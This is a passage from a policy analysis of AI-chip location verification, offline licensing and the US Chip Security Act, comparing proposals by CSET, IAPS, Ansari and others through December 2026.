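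The argument is strong against a remote shutdown, has some force against licences, and is much weaker against a location check. Someone who stole a landmark server's key could not use it to read a customer's data or turn off a chip. At worst, they might produce false evidence about where some chips were. The check still adds software that could contain mistakes, but Nvidia's existing software could too.

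The Center for AI Safety Action Fund gave a similar reply to the backdoor objection. It argued that a backdoor gives someone hidden access, whereas a location check could be open software that uses the same secure channels as Nvidia's attestation service and runs separately from the customer's work. The owner would control the software, it said, which helps answer fears of spying but presumably also lets the owner turn the check off. The fund also estimated that timing could locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km), which seems optimistic for regions with few nearby servers.

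Reber said Nvidia would support diagnostic and monitoring tools that ran with the customer's knowledge and consent. He distinguished controls that manufacturers build into a chip from software that users choose to turn on, such as a phone's "find my phone" feature. This position was compatible with the location software Nvidia developed later that year, but not with a mandatory check.

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office and one of the Action Plan's architects, spoke about the proposals on Bloomberg Television at about the same time. The Star's *US explores better location trackers for AI chips, official says* (2025) quotes him saying that officials were discussing "the types of software or physical changes" that could improve location tracking. Only software changes could have been applied to chips already sold. Digital Watch's *The US considers chip tracking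 to prevent smuggling to China* reports that officials had not yet spoken directly with Nvidia or AMD about the idea, although the plan called for collaboration with industry.

Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China* listed several objections to tracking: it could make chips more expensive, give hackers new ways to attack them, and lead other countries to demand their own tracking features. Cost is the least serious objection to a location check that uses existing chips and a few hundred servers.

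The concern that China might demand the same verification is harder to dismiss. But such a demand would be less damaging with location verification than with a licensing system, because a chip could respond to both Chinese and American servers without giving either government a way to shut it down.

The more general objection was that customers would buy from someone else. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already called the American chip restrictions a failure and warned that they were speeding up China's chip development. The H20 dispute suggested that even a proposal for tracking could make buyers nervous. But the check was mainly intended for chips that the United States did not allow in China at all, so Nvidia would lose few lawful sales of those chips because of Chinese distrust. Distrust among buyers in the Gulf or South-East Asia would have been a bigger commercial problem.

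### Trackers hidden in the packaging

On August 13, Reuters reported that US authorities had been secretly putting location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips. Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), which reproduces much of the report, says investigators used the trackers only in selected shipments they considered likely to be diverted. The Bureau of Industry and Security is typically involved, and the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations sometimes take part. American investigators have used such trackers for decades to follow other controlled goods, such as aircraft parts.

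One 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had large trackers on the boxes, some about the size of a smartphone, and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and inside the servers. Smugglers knew to look for trackers, and one source had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing them from Dell and Super Micro servers. Reuters could not establish how often investigators used trackers or when they started. Dell said it was not aware of a government programme to put trackers in its shipments, and Nvidia said it did not install secret tracking devices in its products.

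Nvidia's denial is compatible with the report, because a tracker in a box is not part of the chip. Investigators can use one without the chipmaker's help, and it can follow a server that is switched off. It may show the warehouse where the goods changed hands, which could help prosecutors build a case against the people involved. But the tracker follows only the packaging or server it is attached to, so investigators lose track of the chip once someone throws away the box or finds the device.

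A location check works only after the chip has been delivered and is online, but it can then be repeated for years, even if the owner moves the chip to another server. The key is in the chip, so it is much harder to remove than a tracker on a box. The check would also cover every chip that had the software, including those nobody suspected. In the case of the Malaysian shell company, a tracker in the original packaging would probably have shown a lawful delivery, while a later location check could have shown that the chips were no longer responding from Malaysia.

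### Nvidia's optional location software

In December, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in, and had demonstrated it privately in recent months. The software would be an optional update for customers. It would measure the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, whereas the earlier demonstration on H100s had used rented Google servers. It would also use the chip's confidential computing features, which include attestation. An Nvidia official said it would locate chips about as accurately as other internet-based services can. The software would come first to Blackwell chips, which have better attestation features than the older Hopper and Ampere generations, though Nvidia was looking at options for those too.

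Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* summarises an account in The Register, a technology news site, which describes the method as little more than a ping. The software would check the response time against a table of expected values. This would work well for customers looking for misplaced equipment, but it would work against a smuggler only if there were a server close to the declared location.

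Suppose a smuggler claimed that a chip in Shenzhen was in Frankfurt. If the server timing the chip's reply was in Singapore, Nvidia might expect the reply after 150 milliseconds, and the smuggler could delay it to match. If the server was in Frankfurt, Nvidia would expect a reply within a few milliseconds, but a round trip to Shenzhen would take at least 60, even at the speed of light in a vacuum.

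Nvidia's own announcement, published the same week, described an optional service for monitoring power use, temperature, errors and software settings across a company's data centres. It did not mention a timing check, and it repeated that Nvidia's chips have no hardware tracking technology or kill switches. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* noted that Nvidia had not formally confirmed that the software could determine a chip's location.

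Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* concluded that the software could track chips' locations because customers would be able to view their chips by "compute zone", a group of machines in the same place. But Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* for the version released in 2026 shows that new machines start out unassigned and that the customer puts them into zones. The zones help customers organise an inventory, but they are not evidence of where a chip is, because an owner could assign a machine in Shenzhen to a zone called Singapore.

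To use the released product, a data centre's operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server and enrols it with a token from Nvidia's website. The agent collects readings from the chips and sends them to an Nvidia-hosted portal, where the operator can view them. By default, Nvidia keeps the data for 365 days. The agent cannot change how a chip works, so neither Nvidia nor a hacker could use its normal functions to shut down a data centre.

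The service also runs a daily attestation of the firmware on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, according to Nvidia's announcement of the general release. This is stronger evidence than the other readings, because an owner could alter the agent to report a false temperature but could not produce a valid attestation without a genuine chip or its key. Without a timing check, the attestation does not establish where the chip is.

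Nvidia made the agent's code public so that customers could check what it collects. The accompanying description (Nvidia, 2026) lists power, temperature, memory, network activity and similar measurements, but not location. It also describes an offline mode that saves the data to the owner's files. The public code helps answer concerns about spying, but it cannot show what the chip's firmware does, which was the Chinese regulator's main question.

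The released software differs considerably from the check that Cotton's bill would have required:

| | Nvidia's released software | The check in the 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to use it | The data centre's operator, unless a contract with Nvidia requires it | The Commerce Department, for all covered chips before export or transfer |
| How it establishes location | The operator assigns each machine to a zone | By a method that the department considers feasible |
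| Who sees the data | The operator and Nvidia | The department could keep a record of each chip's location and user |
| What an unwilling owner can do | Not install it, remove it, keep the data offline or assign a false zone | Disconnect the chip or tamper with the check, which could lead to a report to the government |

Nvidia's software is voluntary, so an unwilling owner can avoid it by not installing it, and does not have to explain why a chip is missing from the inventory. The software could still help an honest cloud company notice that a customer or employee had removed some chips. It might also expose a careless smuggler who installed it for the maintenance alerts. Nvidia could then perhaps work out how the chips got there, as Tom's Hardware suggests, but it could not switch them off.

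A mandate would change the owner's incentives more than the technology. The owner could still disconnect a chip from the network, but the regulator would expect the chip to respond to location checks and could refuse further exports to a buyer whose chips stopped responding. Nvidia can create a similar incentive through its contracts, and in 2026 it began requiring some cloud companies outside the United States to use its software. These contracts bind only the customers Nvidia deals with, so they don't cover a smuggler who buys from a reseller.

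## 2026: Location checks compared with inspections, and the Chip Security Act in Congress

In a 2026 study called *Tracking AI Chips*, three CSET researchers compared ways to prove where chips are and preferred ping-based checks to inspections. The same year, a House committee approved a revised Chip Security Act, which would require proof of chips' locations. The bill would accept either method and, in some cases, a company's assurance that it still has its chips.

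### Five kinds of check

Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote the study with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, described five kinds of check to Tavenner. An inspector can visit the data centre, examine chips the owner mails in, or view chips over a video link. A company can use inventory software to track its own machines. The fifth kind, geolocation, includes satellite positioning, ping-based checks, and topology-based methods, which estimate a chip's position from the networks it connects to.

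CSET asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Repeatability matters because a single check proves little about the following month, as the Malaysian shell company case showed. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

A smuggler could exploit the methods that failed. Cheap equipment can fake ordinary satellite signals. A chip that arrives in a parcel from Singapore may have spent the past year in Shenzhen, and inventory software that relies on the owner to enter a location will record whatever the owner types.

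The two methods that passed can also be beaten. Inspectors can miss things, and smugglers could extract a chip's key, as Tee and Happel warn. But extracting a key requires a laboratory, which makes it harder than typing in a false location.

CSET recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria. A company with one large data centre might prefer a visit, while a manufacturer with customers in 50 countries would probably choose pings.

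### The cost of finding a diverted chip

The researchers compared the two methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, modelling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would probably detect. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario.

By a rough calculation, pings have a cost advantage over inspections. With 300 landmark servers, the middle of the IAPS range that Transformer reported, the system would cost $7.5 million a year, and checking another thousand chips would add almost nothing. If an inspection costs $10,000 and the chips are spread over 2,000 sites, visiting each site once a year would cost $20 million. Even if inspectors found every diverted chip, pings would find more per dollar as long as they detected at least 38% of the diverted chips.

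In the same calculation, visits to only 500 sites would cost $5 million, less than the servers. Inspections could also be the better option if smugglers learned to copy keys cheaply, so that most diverted chips passed the ping-based check. Since inspections were never the better option in the simulation, CSET presumably considers such cases unlikely or expects visits to cost more than in this example. The range of assumptions matters more than the number of scenarios, because seven uncertain quantities with ten possible values each would already give 10 million combinations.

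Counting detected chips also leaves out deterrence. Feldgoise expects location checks to give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on evading them, but thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling this would deter. If the checks deterred all smuggling, they would detect no diverted chips and would look like a waste of money by this measure.

Feldgoise also said that ping-based checks have serious limitations, such as missing chips that are switched off. CSET sees inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results. Feldgoise thinks smuggling cannot be prevented completely, and describes the aim as detecting and disrupting large smuggling rings. An imperfect check might be enough for that, because a ring that moves thousands of chips only has to make a mistake with some of them to attract an investigator.

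### What a regulator could introduce within a year

The IAPS guide to near-term verification covers methods a regulator could introduce in about a year. Like CSET, IAPS thinks inspections are effective but too costly to use routinely. It suggests pinging many chips to look for anomalies, then inspecting in person or by video when something looks wrong.

Video failed CSET's security criterion, but IAPS includes it as a cheaper alternative to a visit, with an auditor telling the person holding the camera where to go. IAPS acknowledges that the owner could stage the scene or fake the video with AI. A video call seems reasonable for asking why one rack of chips has stopped responding, but it would be weak evidence that 10,000 chips were where they should be.

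IAPS recommends that exporters check who is buying the chips by using specialised services to search corporate filings and other public records for hidden links to restricted companies. This might expose a shell company before it receives any chips, but it would not reveal a later resale. Exporters could also check what the chips are for by comparing the buyer's declared purpose with its known business. An order for 2,400 AI chips from a furniture wholesaler, for example, would be suspicious. Cloud companies could run the same check on their customers.

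This way of checking use is much more modest than the meters and training records that other researchers have proposed. It doesn't depend on any feature of the chip, so a regulator could start soon, but it can't show what a customer who seems legitimate does with the hardware after delivery.

The Bureau of Industry and Security would struggle to do all this itself. IAPS describes the agency's budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated, and doubts that the $450 million requested for the 2027 fiscal year would be enough. The landmark servers would cost less than 3% of that sum even at the highest estimate, so a shortage of people to investigate the results is probably the bigger constraint. IAPS suggests that exporters or independent auditors could do some of the checking, with the agency accrediting the auditors. No such accreditation system exists yet, and it would need safeguards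 because an auditor who depends on exporters for business has a reason not to find missing chips.

### The committee's version of the Chip Security Act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Bill Huizenga, the bill's sponsor, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that it had benefited from industry feedback and technical assistance from the administration. Most of the changes since May 2025 gave companies more time or gave the Commerce Department more discretion.

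The committee's text does not require any one design. It defines a "chip security mechanism" as one based on software, firmware, hardware or physical security, including periodic audits at the buyer's approved site. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a later version dated June 28 and offered for the annual defence bill, lists three options: audits or inventories, attestations by a trusted company, and ping-based checks using secure software or firmware. The department could also accept any other method that showed with "significant confidence" that nobody had illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. Destinations of concern are countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, and any others the department adds.

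An attestation here is a company's statement that all its chips are accounted for, not a message signed by a chip. An American company could make one if the department was satisfied that the company kept secure control of the chips during operation, repair and disposal. A July 2025 House draft limited this option to companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries. The June 2026 text adds any other entity the department considers reliable.

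Such a company would probably rely on inventory software, which failed CSET's security criterion. But a large cloud provider has much more to lose from a false statement than a shell company. The June text lets the department account for this by setting different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, the department could let a large American provider vouch for its own data centre in Malaysia but require pings from the customers of a little-known reseller nearby.

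Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. Rehman is a blogger without legal training, but the objection is sound. If smugglers know that the next audit is a year away, they can ship the chips the day after this one and have 12 months to disappear. Random visits averaging one a year would be better, but would still leave a 78% chance of no visit in the first three months. The bill as written would allow the department to require surprise visits but would not oblige it to.

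### What changed between the versions

| | Bill of May 2025 | Committee text of March 2026 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What the mechanism has to check | The chip's location | Whether someone illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern | The same |
| How far the department has to go | As far as is "feasible and appropriate" | Also "to the maximum extent practicable" | As far as is consistent with its own recommendations |
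| What companies report | Credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Any failure to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, including tampering | The same, if the department chooses to require it |
| Deadline for studying stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | Two years |
| If the department finds them appropriate | It must require them within two more years | It may require them within two more years | The same |

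The new reporting rule is much stricter than the old one in one respect. Under the committee's text, companies would have to report a chip that stopped responding, which the 2025 bill had left unclear. They would first get a reasonable time to investigate or repair the mechanism, so most minor faults, such as broken cables, should not need to be reported. However, the June amendment says only that the final rule "may" include this requirement. Without it, the department could require a check on every chip but not be told which chips had failed.

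The rule became narrower in another respect, because the 2026 versions concentrate on diversion to destinations of concern. If a buyer in Kuala Lumpur sold its chips to an unapproved company in Jakarta, a location check could confirm that the chips were not in China. The sale might still be illegal, but the check would not reveal it.

The July 2025 draft deleted the original bill's studies of workload verification and of ways to change how illegally acquired chips function, and the June 2026 amendment also omits them. The amendment specifies only methods to prevent tampering, but it also includes any others the department thinks could prevent unauthorised use. Congress had therefore moved away from metering and operating licences, at least in this bill.

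The amendment states that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, a geofencing mechanism (one that restricts a chip outside a permitted area), or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. This should reassure manufacturers, but it does not forbid the department from requiring these features, and another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers. A foreign customer worried about a future kill switch would still have to trust the US government not to require one under a different law.

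### The Commerce Department's discretion

Under the June amendment, the department would start an assessment on the day the Act became law. It would report to Congress within 210 days, propose rules within 270 and finish them within a year. The report would recommend mechanisms and could suggest looser export controls for chips that have them. Because the rules would have to follow these recommendations, a department that doubted the value of location checks could choose to recommend only light requirements.

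The department could also waive any of the requirements if it found that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its existing powers had not dealt with the problem of competing foreign chips. It would have to send Congress a quantitative analysis at least 30 days beforehand. The 2025 draft required only seven days' notice, but it also required the department to first try extending US export controls to the foreign chips.

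The department's power to collect information grew. For its record of chips' locations and users, it could now demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling or guarding the chips, not just from holders of export licences. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that the Act does not permit government surveillance and that chip operators already collect more revealing data, such as power use. This is fair with regard to what the chips are used to compute, but a national register of who holds which chips would still give the US government considerable information that some buyers would prefer it not to have. Rehman would make the register compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty.

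The Act would not apply to chips in the United States, so someone who bought them in Ohio and flew them to Shenzhen might never have to disable a location check. It would also exclude products not designed or marketed for data centres, although some companies have used gaming processors for AI training.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That is about $2 million a year, less than the lowest IAPS estimate for the landmark servers alone, so companies would presumably pay for most of the checking.

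### Whether the checks are feasible

The chip industry had objected to the bill from early on. In July 2025, the trade groups Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet called its tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. The assessment in the June 2026 amendment gives them part of what they wanted, though it would come after the Act passed.

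The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill again in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes the association calling the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The article also cites a November 12 interview with MIT Technology Review in which Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could implement the measures. He summed up their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this."

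Foster, who supports the bill, said that Nvidia never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Still, his account is easy to believe, because Nvidia had privately demonstrated location software by December 2025. The mandate as a whole also seems feasible, since a company could comply by letting an auditor count its chips.

The criticism that location checks are untested is stronger. Researchers have tried ping-based checks on small numbers of chips, but nobody has published results from hundreds of thousands of chips, including some held by smugglers trying to cheat. The association also represents companies other than Nvidia, whose chips may not have the same security features. The longer deadline in the 2026 text helps with this. Transformer noted that major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years, so the original 180 days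 would have been far too short if the bill had required new hardware. IAPS thought six months might be enough for a software or firmware check, and the 2026 text allows twice that.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because it would need vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation. This argument overstates what the Act would require, since periodic checks from a few hundred servers could establish that a chip was not in China. The article's stronger objection is that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it.

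Even checks that worked perfectly could have little effect if the government lost interest in the controls they support. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, told Transformer in 2025 that location verification makes sense only while the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips. The December 2025 decision to allow sales of the H200 reduced the range of smuggling that checks could detect, although they were still needed for more powerful chips, which remained restricted.

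### The defence bill in December 2026

The Act's best chance of becoming law in 2026 was as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. The House approved its version of the bill on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House bill with the version approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee.

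American Compass, a conservative think tank, joined two other conservative groups in asking House leaders to keep the Chip Security Act in the final bill. They said it was reportedly already in a package of amendments to the Senate version, along with two other measures. The AI OVERWATCH Act would write existing limits on sales of the most advanced chips into law, and the MATCH Act would press allies to align their controls on chipmaking equipment. The Chip Security Act had been the least controversial of the three in the House committee, where the others passed by 42 to 2 and 36 to 8.

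On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills that would restrict chip sales to China. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) calls this a significant endorsement but does not name the bills. As of December 5, 2026, the Chip Security Act was not yet law, and Congress was still deciding which chip measures to include in the defence bill.

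If the June version became law at the end of December, the department would have until the end of 2027 to finish its first rule. Smugglers could move about 230,000 more chips to China in that time if they continued at the average rate Epoch AI estimates for 2024 and 2025. Stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until the end of 2030.

Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans to go further in 2027 by introducing a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip. The licence would be checked before the chip could connect.

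## 2026: Classifying and scoring the proposals

Bill Foster's planned bill would need chips that stop working without a licence. How close such chips are to being ready depends on how researchers classify them, and by 2026 they had several ways to do so. The broadest is a taxonomy that Samar Ansari of the University of Chester published in April. It groups 20 mechanisms by what a government would use them for. Seven are for monitoring how people use computing power, six are for verifying claims about that use, and seven are for enforcement, which means preventing or penalising violations.

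### Twenty mechanisms on four steps

Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-step scale, adapted from the nine readiness levels that the flexHEG memo also used.

| Step | Meaning | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable (levels 7–9) | A working prototype or product exists | Cloud companies' records; recognising AI training when the operator cooperates; power monitoring; analysis of trade data | Physical inspection | Cloud companies refusing customers; export controls; legal reporting duties for large training runs |
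| Near-term (levels 4–6) | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Recognising training that a developer disguises; identity checks on cloud customers; location checks in software; a chip registry | Attestation with security features already on sale | Limits on cluster size imposed outside the chip; comprehensive controls on chip production |
| Requires research and development (levels 2–3) | Technically plausible, but without a working prototype | Counting operations on the chip | Trusted execution environments that attest to a workload; records of training runs; claims checked by a guarantee processor; attestation that withstands a state | Off-switches; remote disablement; licences enforced by the chip |
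| Speculative (level 1) | A concept with no clear way to build it | None | Training runs that start only when several parties approve | Bandwidth limits on the chip; remote disablement, because states may refuse it |

Some mechanisms appear twice because only the easier of two versions is ready. For example, a cloud company can already recognise ordinary training on its own machines, but nobody has shown that it can do so reliably when customers disguise the training.

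None of the eight mechanisms in the top row needs a new feature in the chip. Export controls are law, and refusing a customer is a business decision. Power meters belong to the equipment around the chip, and software that recognises training can use the chip's own readings. At least seven of the 20 mechanisms, including identity checks, inspections and controls on chip factories, are not hardware features, so the top row does not show that 40% of chip mechanisms are ready. Every mechanism in which the chip itself would enforce a rule is on one of the two lowest steps.

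The ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work, made without surveying experts or commissioning an independent review. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the lower rating. Ansari acknowledges that chip companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret.

A few of the ratings are debatable even on Ansari's own definitions. Bandwidth limits on the chip are rated speculative, although Ansari quotes a source saying that someone could potentially develop them, which seems closer to the next rating up. The low rating may partly reflect doubts that such limits would remain useful as distributed training improves. Remote disablement gets a second, lower rating because governments might not accept it. Usefulness and political acceptance both matter, but they don't affect whether engineers could build a mechanism.

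Software location checks might deserve a higher rating, because researchers had already tried a basic version on H100s and Nvidia had privately demonstrated its own by December 2025. A few months later, IAPS called these checks "novel" in its own ratings, meaning that nobody yet used them to enforce export controls or in any other verification system. A mechanism with a working prototype can still be novel in that sense, so the two scales measure somewhat different things.

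### A workshop on four options

Experts in hardware security, machine learning and policy had compared a shorter list of proposals at a workshop in August 2024. O'Gara and colleagues based their paper on the workshop. Gabriel Kulp, one of the paper's three lead authors, had also worked on RAND's January 2024 study but contributed to this paper in a personal capacity.

The paper covers four options: verifying what a training run or a deployed model did, verifying which chips are connected in a cluster, verifying location, and offline licensing. For each, it discusses how the mechanism could work, how someone might defeat it and what researchers still need to find out. Licensing is the most restrictive option, and O'Gara and colleagues say governments might choose it if the risks from AI came to justify it, or for less trusted buyers.

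All four options had much the same problems. Owners could tamper with the hardware, and a badly designed mechanism could expose their data. Adding the mechanisms would take time and money and could disrupt data centres. The mechanisms would also have to keep working as AI changed, and to suit companies that use different chips and connect them differently.

The options also share many parts. Licensing and metering both need a counter that the owner cannot turn back, and several designs need protected memory, a reliable clock or a tamper-resistant casing. Money spent on such a counter would therefore help more than one design, which a ranking that treats the designs as competitors does not show.

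O'Gara and colleagues recommend preparing a set of tools that governments and developers can choose whether to use, rather than selecting a single best one. They argue that researchers can't predict which policies governments will want, and that new hardware takes too long to develop to wait until those policies are known.

### What to compare

A mechanism can be easy to build but also easy to defeat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of GPS tracking as medium, estimates that it would take two to four years of work, and notes that GPS is easy to fake. A fair comparison needs to consider readiness and effectiveness separately, along with cost, privacy, whether the mechanism covers chips already sold, how its controller could misuse it, and whether anyone would buy the chips.

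Effectiveness is hard to rate even for familiar methods. IAPS considers three kinds of adversary: organisations linked to a state, firms that buy through shell companies, and brokers whose main business is reselling chips. It gives on-site inspections its highest rating for effectiveness. But it describes a 2026 indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly filled a data centre with dummy servers to fool inspectors. The dummies had real-looking labels and serial numbers, and one of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. IAPS wants inspectors to check that the equipment works, which would make this trick harder.

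IAPS also gives its highest rating to random return requests, under which the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send a particular chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office. The CSET study had found that mailing in chips failed at least one of its four criteria, security. The short deadline probably explains part of the difference, since it leaves little time to bring a chip back from another country. But a flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours, so the top rating seems generous unless the embassy can also confirm where the parcel was sent from.

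IAPS's assessment of cost includes the price of the equipment, the work for companies, and the difficulty for the Bureau of Industry and Security, though it judges the last two informally instead of calculating them. Ansari's taxonomy leaves out economic costs, including the chip area and electricity a mechanism would use. A guarantee processor and a simple location check could therefore get the same readiness rating even if one slowed every training run.

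Privacy often conflicts with the strength of the evidence. A location check reveals little about the owner's work, and IAPS classes it as "not invasive". A mechanism that proves what a training run did has to examine the run, even if it reports only a yes or no. Ansari expects every privacy-preserving method to weaken verification somewhat.

Coverage matters because old chips keep working for years. IAPS cites a study of 1,056 data-centre chips in which about 0.45% a year needed physical replacement. At that rate, only about 2% would fail in five years. Most chips without a new mechanism will therefore stay in use until their owners decide to upgrade, and smugglers who cannot buy replacements legally may keep them longer than other owners.

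Better security against tampering by a chip's owner does not prevent misuse by whoever controls the mechanism, and it gives the controller more power. Aarne and Petrie distinguish rules that apply to everyone from mechanisms that let an authority restrict particular users' chips at its discretion. Discretionary mechanisms are easier to abuse, but they could also be useful if a government secretly kept some chips and claimed to have lost them, because the authority could cut off those chips without stopping any others.

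A mechanism has to be acceptable to buyers. Ansari points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of its members and has no power to switch off their reactors. A government that allows nuclear inspectors into its power stations might still refuse chips that a foreign official could disable. Buyers also have little reason to accept a chip with a lock if they can get a similar one without it.

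### Firms, well-resourced groups and states

Ansari sorts adversaries by their resources. Firms that want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties would mostly look for software weaknesses. Signed firmware and a properly enforced start-up check could in principle counter these attempts. Well-resourced groups outside government, based where the authorities leave them alone, could also physically tamper with some chips. States could use their specialised laboratories to study a chip in far more detail.

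Even so, Ansari considers it economically implausible for a state to break the protection on thousands of chips one at a time. The greater danger is that a state could interfere with the chips' design or manufacture, because one hidden flaw could affect a whole production run. Inspecting chips after delivery might not reveal such a flaw, so factories need checks too.

Because of these differences, Ansari sets two standards. Cheating should cost firms and well-resourced groups more than complying, and cheating by states should leave evidence that someone can later find. Ansari again draws a comparison with nuclear inspections, which aim to detect cheating because inspectors cannot physically prevent it.

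One argument for tamper-evident hardware is that nobody knows how to guarantee anything stronger. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that the designers of current tamper-resistance standards, such as FIPS 140-3, did not explicitly have state attackers in mind. A manufacturer therefore cannot use FIPS 140-3 certification to show that a chip would resist a state. The agenda calls for new specifications that address such attackers. Tamper-evident hardware has a more modest aim, and a government could start using it before anyone can build a chip that fully resists tampering.

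The cost standard is harder to apply to adversaries who have no legal way to comply. A smuggler's customer in China can't choose to pay a licence fee, so the alternative to breaking the lock is not having the chip. At a rental price of $3 an hour, a year of continuous use is worth about $26,000. An attack that cost $5,000 a chip would be worth paying for, even though it would be far too expensive for a company that only wanted to avoid filling in a form.

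The evidence standard works only if somebody inspects the chips and the owner cares about the result. CNAS's three settings are useful here because they sort owners by whether they mind being caught. Tamper-evident casings could deter a state that has signed a treaty, since it may fear exposure even if it has excellent laboratories. They might not deter a small smuggling ring, which has far fewer resources but may not care whether its chips show signs of tampering. Choosing the right protection therefore requires knowing more than an adversary's resources.

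The tiers can still help find weak points in a design. Petrie allowed about 40,000 transistors for each of the thousands of licence-checking blocks on a die. Ansari thinks this is tight once designers add the defences that makers of smart cards and payment terminals have found necessary. Blocks five times as large would still take up only about 2.5% of an H100's transistors, so space on the chip is unlikely to be the main obstacle, but more complicated blocks would take longer to design and test. Some of the defences may also be unnecessary, because the standard version of Petrie's block holds no secret key for an attacker to steal.

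### Where offline licensing belongs

The licensing that Foster has in mind would fall under several entries in Ansari's taxonomy. The entry on remote attestation, under verification, describes a licence that a regulator renews periodically. RAND's version appears under off-switches, and a separate entry on remote disablement covers chips whose licences the issuer declines to renew. The entry on compute licensing combines legal duties for developers with operating licences that the chip would enforce.

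These four entries cover every step of the scale. Legal reporting duties are deployable now, and attestation with commercial security features is near-term. Licences that the chip enforces require research and development, and remote disablement is speculative, partly for political reasons. Whether "licensing" is ready therefore depends on which of the four is meant. The classification shows that the ready parts are those that leave the chip running. But it can also make one design look like several, since Petrie's blocks are used as an example of metering, attestation and off-switches.

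CNAS (2024) uses a simpler division, between verification and operating licences. Offline licensing falls entirely under operating licences, which enforce restrictions. This division keeps the link between licences and evidence clear, but it does not distinguish a firmware update that might take a year from new circuits that would take several, because both are operating licences.

Koopmanschap and Barten classify mechanisms by the part of an international agreement that each one supports. They list offline licensing under authorization and kill switches under hardware-level controls, although one circuit could serve as both. Of the eight proposals they compare, three include firmware-based licensing and four include kill switches. They classify both mechanisms as ways to keep monitored data centres from breaking the rules, although licensing can also stop chips in undeclared data centres.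 They assess only technical feasibility, so they do not count a foreign buyer's objections against either mechanism.

Three of the five sorting questions have the same answer for every version of offline licensing. It helps enforce rules about who may use a chip and for how much work, it restricts use instead of just providing evidence, and it makes the chip slow down or stop when the licence runs out. The other two answers depend on whether the check is in firmware, which the manufacturer can update, or in circuits on the die, which nobody can change after manufacture. Petrie has proposed both versions.

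The five questions bring out this difference but do not cover how well the lock works, what it costs or who signs the licences. The answers could be the same for two chips even if one got its licences from Washington and the other needed the approval of five governments, a difference that would matter a great deal to a buyer.

Comparing the two versions on the broader criteria gives a fuller picture:

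| Criterion | Licence check in firmware | Licence circuits across the die |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | May be enough against firms, but very unlikely to stop a state | Could make each chip expensive to unlock, but nobody has tested it |
| Readiness | Uses existing security features; Petrie hoped for release within a year | A design that would take years to manufacture |
| Cost and performance | Mostly the cost of writing firmware | About 0.5% of the chip by Petrie's estimate, and a more complicated layout |
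| Privacy | The issuer learns which chips are in use, and perhaps who uses them | The same, and isolated sites must send out random numbers |
| Chips already sold | Some, if their owners install the update | None |
| Misuse by the controller | The issuer can cut off a customer, and the manufacturer can change the check | The issuer can cut off a customer, but nobody can change the check |
| Acceptability to buyers | Buyers depend on the issuer | The same, for the life of the chip |

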